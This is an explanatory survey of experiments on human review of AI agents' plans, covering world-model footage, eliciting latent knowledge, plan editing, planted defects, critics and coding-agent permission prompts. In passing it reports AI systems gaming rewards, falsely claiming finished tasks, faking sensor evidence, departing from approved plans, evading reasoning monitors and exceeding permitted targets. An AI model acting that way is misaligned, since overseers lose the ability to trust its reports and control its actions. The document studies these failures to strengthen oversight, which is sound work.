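### Apples in a blurry arena

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena in first person, as 96×72-pixel images. It had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. The other version contained two blocks that the agent was not supposed to touch, because the distance between them determined its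 reward.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arenas, which gave the world-model about 10 million frames to learn from. The labelling took another ten hours. Contractors watched short clips of imagined behaviour and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. They drew it higher as the agent approached an apple and dropped it to the bottom when the agent came too close to an edge or a block. They labelled 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 clips the program had composed for the highest or lowest predicted scores.

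In the arena with the edge, the finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its attempts. A standard trial-and-error agent learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. Removing the recordings of those mistakes from the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

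In the arena with the blocks, the trial-and-error agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high and barely attempted the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it still touched the blocks in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

In this experiment, people trained a reward model to review the agent's plans because they couldn't have reviewed them fast enough themselves. In each round of planning, the planner predicted 128 possible futures, chose the one with the best score and carried out its first 50 steps. An attempt lasted up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds, so it could involve 18 rounds and 2,304 predicted futures. A contractor needed about 90 seconds to sketch a 50-step clip, so sketching only the steps the agent carried out would have taken 27 minutes for 15 seconds of action. Approving or refusing each clip would be quicker, but still too slow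 to keep up with the agent.

The footage was often poor. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the blocks were out of sight in the first frame, the world-model put them in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to score a clip zero if it was too blurry to follow, the same score as for an agent looking at a wall. This was sensible for training an agent to eat apples, but it would be a bad rule for reviewing plans because it would treat unreadable footage as harmless.

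Rahtz and colleagues hoped that people could decide whether an agent was safe by watching it act in the world-model from start to finish, but their world-model wasn't accurate enough. So they chose some of the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual arena, which they note would not be possible for a real-world task. More data would probably have improved the footage only up to a point, and they expected better video models to help more. Robotics researchers have since worked extensively on such models, as the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* shows.

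### A language model as the viewer

Better predicted video still has to be reviewed. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model for this, a neural network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. Their system, FOREWARN, chooses between plans for a robot arm. The arm's control program had learned each task from 100 human demonstrations. It could often do the task properly, but did not reliably choose the right way to do it. For example, when serving a guest a cup of water, it might put its gripper in the water.

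FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan:

1. The control program proposes 100 plans, and FOREWARN reduces them to six distinct ones.
2. A world-model predicts what each plan would lead to over the next 64 steps, or about four seconds.
3. The vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
4. The same model compares the six descriptions with the user's instructions and picks a plan.

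Wu and colleagues tested this on three tasks: picking up a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and moving a fork into a bowl. They then changed the instructions. In the cup task, for example, they said that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to hold the cup by the rim. They compared FOREWARN with a classifier that they had trained to predict directly whether a plan would succeed. Each pair of numbers gives the success rate with the original instructions and then with the new ones:

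| System | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 30%, 50% | 20%, 40% | 10%, 30% |
| Classifier | 80%, 0% | 70%, 10% | 70%, 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80%, 80% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 60% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but the drop in the classifier's performance is too large to be chance. The classifier had learned which plans suited the old instructions and could not take the oil into account. A description such as "grasps the cup by the handle" is still useful when the user's wishes change, which is a reason to give any reviewer a description of the consequences as well as a verdict.

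The descriptions were correct 82 percent of the time on average. When Wu and colleagues gave the system the true future in place of the predicted one, accuracy rose only to 85 percent, so most errors came from describing the outcome rather than predicting it. They also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without any special training. It described outcomes correctly 35 percent of the time from predicted pictures and only 52 percent from real footage, so even accurate footage does not ensure a correct description. In one case, it described the robot as holding the edge of a bag when the robot was holding the middle. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

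FOREWARN would need some changes before it could work as a safety review. It picks the best of the six plans and has no way to reject them all. It also evaluates only the most likely outcome of each plan, so if a plan has a 20 percent chance of knocking over a glass, the description will probably omit the glass. And because Wu and colleagues trained the model on descriptions of how the robot handles the object in each task, its descriptions may omit anything else the arm disturbs.

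### Showing imagined futures to people

People might judge the predicted video better than GPT-4o did, but this needs testing. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (2024), Wenninghoff designed a study to test whether seeing an agent's predicted future helps people understand it. When a user asks about an action, the agent in his prototype predicts its next steps until it expects to reach its goal. The user can then check whether the agent is pursuing the right goal and whether its plan makes sense.

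Wenninghoff planned to show experts recordings of an agent, with and without its imagined future, and ask them to judge whether it could solve a task. In another study, ordinary users would try to predict the agent's next actions. The 2024 paper describes both studies but has no results from either. It also leaves open whether such explanations give people false confidence. That result would matter most to a reviewer, because a convincing video of a plan going well could make people less inclined to look for problems.

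The prototype's pictures were blurry and only 64 by 64 pixels. More seriously, the imagined world did not stay the same. If the agent imagined walking in a circle, it might return to a different place from the one it had left. A reviewer who watches a plan for damage relies on objects staying where they are. If a vase is missing when the camera turns back, the plan may have broken it, or the world-model may have failed to keep it in the scene.

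### Harm outside the picture

Even a sharp and consistent video may not show what matters. In the apple experiment, the contractors' scores would have led the agent to walk up to an apple and stay there, so Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for eating it. The program gave the bonus when the predicted score was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes got the bonus without eating the apple, by walking up to it and turning sharply away so that it disappeared from view. The agent could then turn back and do it again.

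A planner that controls a building could begin its plan by putting buckets over the cameras. The predicted video would then accurately show the inside of a bucket, whatever the rest of the plan did. A reviewer could easily catch this by refusing any plan that blocks a camera's view, but that would rule out most useful plans, because ordinary work also blocks cameras. A robot arm hides the object it is holding, and a closed door hides a room. It would be more practical to require at least one camera to have a view of each place where serious damage could occur, though somebody has to know where those places are.

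Other harms never appear on camera. If the training data contain no Geiger counter readings, the predicted video won't contain any either. The network might still represent radiation internally, because radiation eventually affects something visible, such as whether people fall ill. Unlike a symbolic model that has no fluent for an effect, the network would then contain information about the harm that people might be able to extract.

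### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the predicted video looks perfect. The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many machines for stopping thieves, but people can't operate the machines well enough themselves. A neural network called the predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will record. People judge the predicted videos, another network learns to predict their judgments, and a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted judgment. ReQueST uses much the same design for an easier task.

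Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and a convincing fake ends up on the pedestal. The video shows what looks like the diamond, so people approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly have got the video right without representing the swap somewhere in its calculations, even though that information is not reported to the people judging the plan.

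More cameras would make fakes harder to arrange. Suppose the planner finds 1,000 plans whose predicted video looks perfect, of which 900 protect the diamond and 100 fake it. If it picks one at random, it has a 10 percent chance of picking a fake. A second camera that exposes 90 of the fakes leaves ten among 910 plans, which reduces the chance to about 1 percent. But if cleverer thieves arrive and only nine plans really protect the diamond, ten of the remaining 19 plans are fakes. The second camera still exposes 90 of the 100 fakes, but the planner now picks a fake more than half the time. Extra footage is least reliable when the real task is hardest, since faking success may then be easier than achieving it.

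Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on these sensors because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to be in a situation where people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

### Asking the model what happened

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the model directly whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If it answered "no", people could refuse the plan without understanding how the swap worked. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is their name for the problem of getting a model to report what it represents about such hidden events.

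Developers could attempt this by adding a reporter, like the supervisor that Christiano described to Alfour. The reporter would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People can't label the difficult cases correctly, so developers would train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, such as recordings of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They would then hope that it also answers honestly about cases people don't understand.

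The trouble is that the training could produce either of two reporters. Christiano and colleagues illustrate them with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The predictor and the people each have their own Bayes net. The predictor's might record what is at every point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". An honest reporter, the "direct translator", looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's net and converts it into the human terms. The "human simulator" uses only the video and the list of actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be:

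| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases look like the top two rows, where both reporters get every answer right. Training therefore does not favour honesty, and human mistakes could make it favour the human simulator. If people mislabel five of 1,000 training videos, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995.

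This argument shows only that training could fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But they worry that a method that works for today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to find another, so they look for one that works even in the worst case. They count a method as inadequate if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. A developer with a particular network could reasonably accept a lower standard, but would need some way to tell which reporter the training had produced.

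### Better labels and more varied answers

One proposed remedy is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool observers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and supplies the correct label. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets some answers wrong, so training favours the direct translator.

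But training could also produce a reporter that imitates a far more careful observer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It would do as well on the operator's cases as the direct translator. If the planner later exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows, however, its answer would be that all is well. To prevent this, people could use AI assistants to learn more about the world and label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something, such as how a protein folds, may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can follow. With limited computation, the predictor could therefore still represent facts that neither the people nor their assistants understand.

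Another remedy is for developers to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example by rewarding answers that are hard to predict. This could favor the direct translator, which gives different answers for a real diamond and a perfect fake, over the human simulator, which gives the same answer for both. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes this idea and a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would think there was a 5 percent chance of a fake, the reporter could say "no" in about 5 percent of cases, chosen at random. Its answers would vary, but they wouldn't help the reviewer identify the fakes.

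These results came out of a contest that the center held soon after the original report. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* said at the time that the problem was unsolved in the worst case and that such failures might or might not occur in practice. A later post, the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes another approach to distinguishing a diamond that stays from one that only appears to. The idea is to look for something unusual in how the network arrives at its prediction, even when the predicted picture looks normal.

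FOREWARN, from 2025, offers some practical evidence on this question, although Wu and colleagues designed it for a different purpose. Its vision-language model reads the world-model's internal states directly, as a reporter would, rather than looking at predicted pictures. Its descriptions were right far more often than those GPT-4o gave from the pictures. The comparison is uneven because Wu and colleagues trained their own model for the task but not GPT-4o. Still, the result shows that a language model can learn to describe fairly accurately what a world-model's internal states represent.

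Wu and colleagues' test doesn't show whether their reporter had learned to translate the internal states or to say what a person would see in the footage. They wrote the training descriptions to match the robot's recorded observations, so the second kind of reporter could have done just as well. A more informative test would include events that the cameras miss but the researchers know about, such as a cup cracking on the side facing away. If the reporter described cracks without having seen any labelled examples of hidden damage, that would be evidence that it was translating the internal states.

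## Experiments in which people check an agent's plan

Regardless of how a consequence report is produced, someone has to notice what is wrong with the plan. Researchers have recently measured how well people do this with agents that run on language models. These agents write a plan in ordinary sentences and then carry it out with a web browser or other software. The reviewers saw the steps of a plan or the finished work, but no list of predicted side effects.

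### Editing plans for everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific used an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single simulated action, such as a bank transfer.

The experiment had four groups of about 60 participants. Two groups could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the other two had to accept it. One group of each pair also supervised the agent as it carried out the plan. Before each action, these participants could let the agent proceed, give it feedback or choose a different action themselves.

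He and colleagues chose the tasks using a pilot study in which nine people rated how risky each seemed. The agent's plan had a flaw in all three high-risk tasks and in none of the low-risk ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of a flawed plan.

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan puts both transactions under one main step, but the agent takes only one action per main step, so it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. The credit card plan has no step for looking up the full card number. The repair plan ends with a step that matches none of the agent's available actions, and in the run that He and colleagues print, the agent books the same repair twice.

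He and colleagues graded each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave every necessary detail. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Perceived risk | Flaw in the agent's plan | Share who trusted it | Grade before editing | Grade after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | Two transactions in one step | 84% | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 |
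| Pay a credit card bill | High | No step to look up the card number | 84% | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | High | Last step matches no available action | 94% | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 |
| Set alarms | Low | None | 95% | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 |
| Book flights | Low | None | 86% | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 |
| Plan a trip | Low | None | 81% | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 |

The trust column combines the two groups that could not edit the plan, using the shares that He and colleagues published for each. The last column gives the results for the two groups that could edit it, first without and then with supervision of the execution.

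On average, about 87 percent of the people who could not edit trusted the plans, whether the plans were flawed or sound. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's grade and people's trust in it was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

He and colleagues also report a much stronger correlation, 0.72, between a plan's grade and "calibrated" trust, which means trusting a plan with a grade of 5 or distrusting one with a lower grade. But this mostly follows from the definition, because people who trust nearly every plan count as calibrated whenever the plan is good.

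The measure is also strict for participants in the credit card task. Without any help, the agent completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time despite the flaw, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. But the agent never completed the currency task with an unedited plan, and 84 percent of the people who had to accept that plan still trusted it.

### How often people repaired the plans

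He and colleagues don't count how many participants repaired the plan, but we can estimate it from the currency task, where the agent could succeed only if someone changed the plan. It succeeded for 10 percent of participants in one editing group and 13 percent in the other, or about one in nine. The plan grades fit this estimate. If one participant in ten raised the plan's grade from 2 to 5 and the rest left the plan alone, the average grade would rise from 2 to 2.3.

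This rate is low given that participants had been prepared for the flaw. The tutorial explained that each main step becomes a single action, the interface had a button for splitting a step, and He and colleagues paid a small bonus for every high-quality plan.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Many of their changes made the plans worse. The average grade fell for the repair plan and for all three sound plans. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95 and 89 percent of the time in the two groups that left the plan alone, and 75 and 82 percent of the time in the two that could edit it. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a plan can't damage it this way, but can still refuse a good one.

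Supervising the execution helped most in the trip task. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the user's request. Reviewers couldn't have caught this error by reading the plan, because the agent made it later. The agent succeeded in 6 and 3 percent of cases without supervision, and in only 23 and 22 percent with it.

Across all six tasks, the four groups had success rates between 47 and 56 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. Editing the plan made the work more demanding and frustrating, and participants who did it were less confident in the plan. One wrote that planning was hard and that they had mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". Newer models would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people would still have to find the remaining ones.

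### Planning together with Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Microsoft researchers in which users and agents write the plan together. The system displays the plan as a short list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the software agent that will do it. For example, to make a spreadsheet of recent papers, a web-browsing agent finds the papers and a coding agent then writes the file.

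The user can edit the steps directly, type a request for changes or ask for a new plan, and the agents start work only after the user accepts. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plans as sentences because people find them easier to understand than computer programs, though programs are more flexible. On three of the four sets of test tasks, the median plan had only two steps. Such short plans are quick to read, but one step may cover dozens of clicks that the user has not seen.

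A second check, the action guard, covers some of those clicks. Developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The system always asks the user before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. If the agents need a new plan partway through, the user must approve that too.

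Mozannar and colleagues mainly measured whether a user's help lets the agents finish more tasks. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants with known answers. The agents answered 30.3 percent correctly on their own and 51.9 percent with help from a simulated user, a language model that had access to a human-written solution for each question. When the simulated user ran on a stronger model but had no solutions, they answered 42.6 percent correctly.

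These results show that a well-informed helper is useful, but they provide little evidence about review. In 18 percent of the questions, the first simulated user supplied the final answer itself because the agents had not given one. A simulated user also doesn't get bored or distracted, and none of the questions required it to refuse a harmful plan.

Twelve real people then used the system for an hour each. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, and most found the system easy to use. But they did not always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was taking an aquarium's prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

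*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of 31 task attempts in these sessions ended with a wrong result, even though a person was overseeing the agent. This count excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza and in ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

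Participants complained that the record of the agent's work was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter versions in another study with twelve people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that compared the result with the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

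In a third study, again with twelve people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than before, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason for caution in designing consequence reports, because a clearer report can make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate.

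### Defects planted in finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work to see how often people would notice them. Each of their 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions, two of which contained a defect that passed all the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

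They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. They could run the finished code, so this rate may overstate how often people would catch defects when reviewing a plan.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other cases went wrong:

| Stage | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
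| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people checked the code without looking for anything in particular, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Its output looked correct in a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. In the town with the planned wells, rereading the groundwater forecast is like rerunning the supplied example, because someone still has to think to ask about the springs.

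In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People who knew Python better fixed more of the defects, but how often they used AI agents made no difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Successful cases took nearly twice as long as unsuccessful ones, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of that time must have gone into fixing the defect after finding it.

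Practice with feedback may help too. Participants fixed 28 percent of the defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results from the first. But alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the next defect. That last figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If it holds up, review would probably work less well in daily use, where faults are much rarer. The 39 percent average also depends heavily on the choice of defects, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent.

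*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to planting something harmful. Participants supervised an agent as it used websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers did not tell participants what the study was about. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. This is realistic for an agent that keeps working until somebody stops it, but it does not distinguish approval from inattention.

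### Mistakes in a plan and harm beyond it

These experiments mostly counted mistakes in the work itself, such as a missing transaction, a wrong price or a faulty function. The mistakes usually harmed the person who had asked for the work. Reviewers did not have to trace a chain of effects to people outside the task, such as farmers whose wells run dry.

The nearest case is the television repair, where booking the same repair twice is a side effect in the ordinary sense and could waste a technician's visit. Only about 6 percent of the people who could not edit that plan distrusted it. To foresee the second booking, they would have had to work out what the agent does when it reaches a step it has no action for.

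A consequence report that listed "two repair appointments" would have made the problem obvious, so the experiments may underestimate what reviewers could do with a good report. But most of the plans in these experiments fit on one screen, and a real town's list of effects would not. An experiment could test whether such a list helps reviewers by giving half its participants a list of predicted effects with one harmful effect planted in it.

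### Warnings from a machine

A machine critic is a program that examines an agent's work and warns the reviewer about possible problems. Long before language models existed, aviation psychologists studied how such warnings affect people. They distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it.

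*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who worked without it did better. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help.

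*Automation* reports a comparison of this kind that helps explain the result. People with the aid did modestly better when it worked, but they missed events that it failed to announce. People without the aid faced the same events, so general carelessness can't account for the omissions. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails, and experimenters have to make it fail often enough to measure the effect. The volunteers were students, and professional pilots might behave differently.

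The same trade-off applies to a critic of plans. Suppose that reviewers working alone notice 60 of 100 flaws, and that a critic then flags 80 of the 100. Reviewers confirm 95 percent of the flagged flaws, but they check the rest less carefully and notice only 20 percent of those. They now catch 76 + 4 = 80 flaws instead of 60. But they catch only four of the 20 flaws that the critic missed, when they would have caught 12 on their own. If the critic had flagged only 50 flaws, they would have caught about 58 in total, slightly fewer than without it. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which flaws a critic misses. A critic that shares the planner's world-model will also miss the springs, and the engineer who might have thought of them will be reassured because the critic didn't flag them.

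*CURA* (2026) describes a critic that monitors how an agent behaves on a desktop computer and doesn't rely on the agent's own account. In 64 of the 71 runs in which the agent failed at its task, it ended by claiming that it had finished, and it didn't declare failure in any of them. The critic estimates the risk before the first action and updates the estimate during the run. The median warning came 31 steps ahead. At the same rate of false alarms, the critic caught more failures than a simple rule based on the length of the run.

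CURA's operators choose in advance how many false alarms they will accept, which is difficult when harmful plans are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful. If a critic flags 5 percent of the harmless plans and eight of the harmful ones, the reviewer receives about 58 warnings, of which only about one in seven is correct, and may learn to dismiss them. Flagging only 1 percent of the harmless plans would reduce the false alarms to about ten, but the critic might then flag only five of the harmful plans, and the other five would reach the reviewer without a warning.

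The tests of CURA involved no human reviewers, so they measure what a critic can detect but not how people respond to its warnings. CURA also looks for failed tasks, so it may not flag an agent that succeeds at its task but harms a third party along the way.

### Plans that the agent does not follow

Reviewing a plan is useful only if the agent then carries it out. A symbolic planner's plan is the list of actions the machine will take. A language-model agent instead interprets each sentence of its plan when it reaches that sentence.

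In the experiment by He and colleagues, this interpretation often failed. Participants ended the planning stage with a top-graded plan in 717 cases, but the result was still wrong in 235 of them (33 percent). In about half of the failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

Several users of Magentic-UI said that the agents followed the plan faithfully, but others found that the agents ignored their changes. The agents' log of their actions could also be wrong. In the pizza task, one participant believed a log entry that the cart contained three items, although the browser showed only two.

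These were ordinary mistakes, but an agent might also write one plan for the user and follow another. Developers currently look for this by monitoring the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. That has become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its reasoning compared with earlier models.

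OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so it is more about what the model can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary text, and inferred that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

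Other results for Astra were reassuring. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But if a developer also finds a model's reasoning harder to monitor, it has lost one way of checking whether the model is really better behaved.

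None of these tests examined plans written for a user to approve. Such a plan is probably easier to fake than a chain of thought, because the agent writes it for a reader and could choose wording that wins approval, a concern also raised in the debate over manipulative reports. Reading the plan more carefully would not help if the agent does not intend to follow it.

Software can close part of this gap. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while the user is still editing the plan. A program could then carry out exactly those actions and stop the agent whenever it tried anything else. The reviewer would know what the agent was going to do, though not all the consequences. But agents often have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as a product that has sold out or a website that has changed, and they would have to ask for approval again each time.

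## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents use a language model to write software, run commands and change files. Many of them wait for the user's approval before taking an action, and they already prompt users for it many times a day. The AI company Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Their answers to these prompts are probably the largest record of people approving actions proposed by a machine.

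### What the user sees

A permission prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run or the lines it wants to change in a file, but rarely the effects. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last recorded version. This is harmless if the user has recorded all recent work, but otherwise it erases the unrecorded changes. Similarly, `git push` copies code to another server, which may be a team's private store or a public website. The prompt can look the same in each case, so the user has to know the state of the project to work out what would happen.

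In a plan mode, the agent reads the project without changing it and writes out what it intends to do. The user then approves the plan or asks for a different one. One decision covers many actions, and the user can see what the actions are for. But the plan is a list of steps, not a report of their predicted consequences.

Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so they must be reading at least some of the plans. However, many of these rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach. The rejections show that people check whether a plan does what they want, which is easier than checking that it does no serious harm.

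### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in 2026, gives a slightly lower approval rate of 93 percent. Anthropic attributes the frequent approvals to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This may be right, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because most requests may be harmless and deserve approval.

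Let h be the share of requests that are harmful. Then

refusal rate = h × (refusal rate among harmful requests) + (1 − h) × (refusal rate among harmless requests)

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and compare an attentive reviewer with one who refuses 3 percent of requests at random:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Approval rate |
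|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 95 | 205 | 97% |
| Random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even though one stops nearly all the harm and the other almost none. But the approval rate does limit how much harm a reviewer can stop. If 5 percent of requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused only 3 percent of all requests could stop at most three fifths of the harmful ones.

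Measuring how often people refuse harmful requests requires knowing which requests are harmful, so Anthropic showed a clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. The command appeared in one prompt partway through each session. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. A classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

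This is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the approval rate, though it probably overstates the problem. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well those who refused could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to support making the classifier the default. Still, real users would have to refuse harmful commands several times as often as these testers did to stop even half of them.

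The testers also added little to the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of these. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937.

### Tuning out repeated warnings

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This could be partly because people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, could also explain the drop.

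Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, studied habituation over longer periods. They first used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week, although it partly recovered overnight. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings much less often by the end.

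Adherence fell more slowly among participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and it was still high after three weeks. BYU News, published by the researchers' university, reports a 20 percent improvement. A coding agent could vary its prompts in the same way, but the benefit might not last, because people see far more warnings in three weeks of using a coding agent than in three weeks of installing apps. Habituation to frequent non-security notifications can also carry over to security warnings, especially when the two look alike. Hundreds of prompts about harmless commands may therefore weaken a user's response to a prompt about a dangerous command they have never seen before.

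A more direct approach is to make the most important detail hard to miss. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested changes to security dialogs called attractors. Some are purely visual, while others briefly prevent the user from choosing the dangerous option and direct attention to the information that matters. For `git push`, that information would be the destination. This approach requires the designer to know in advance which detail matters and the software to be able to look it up.

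### Missing what is rare

A second mechanism is that even people who are still looking carefully miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied searches like those for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

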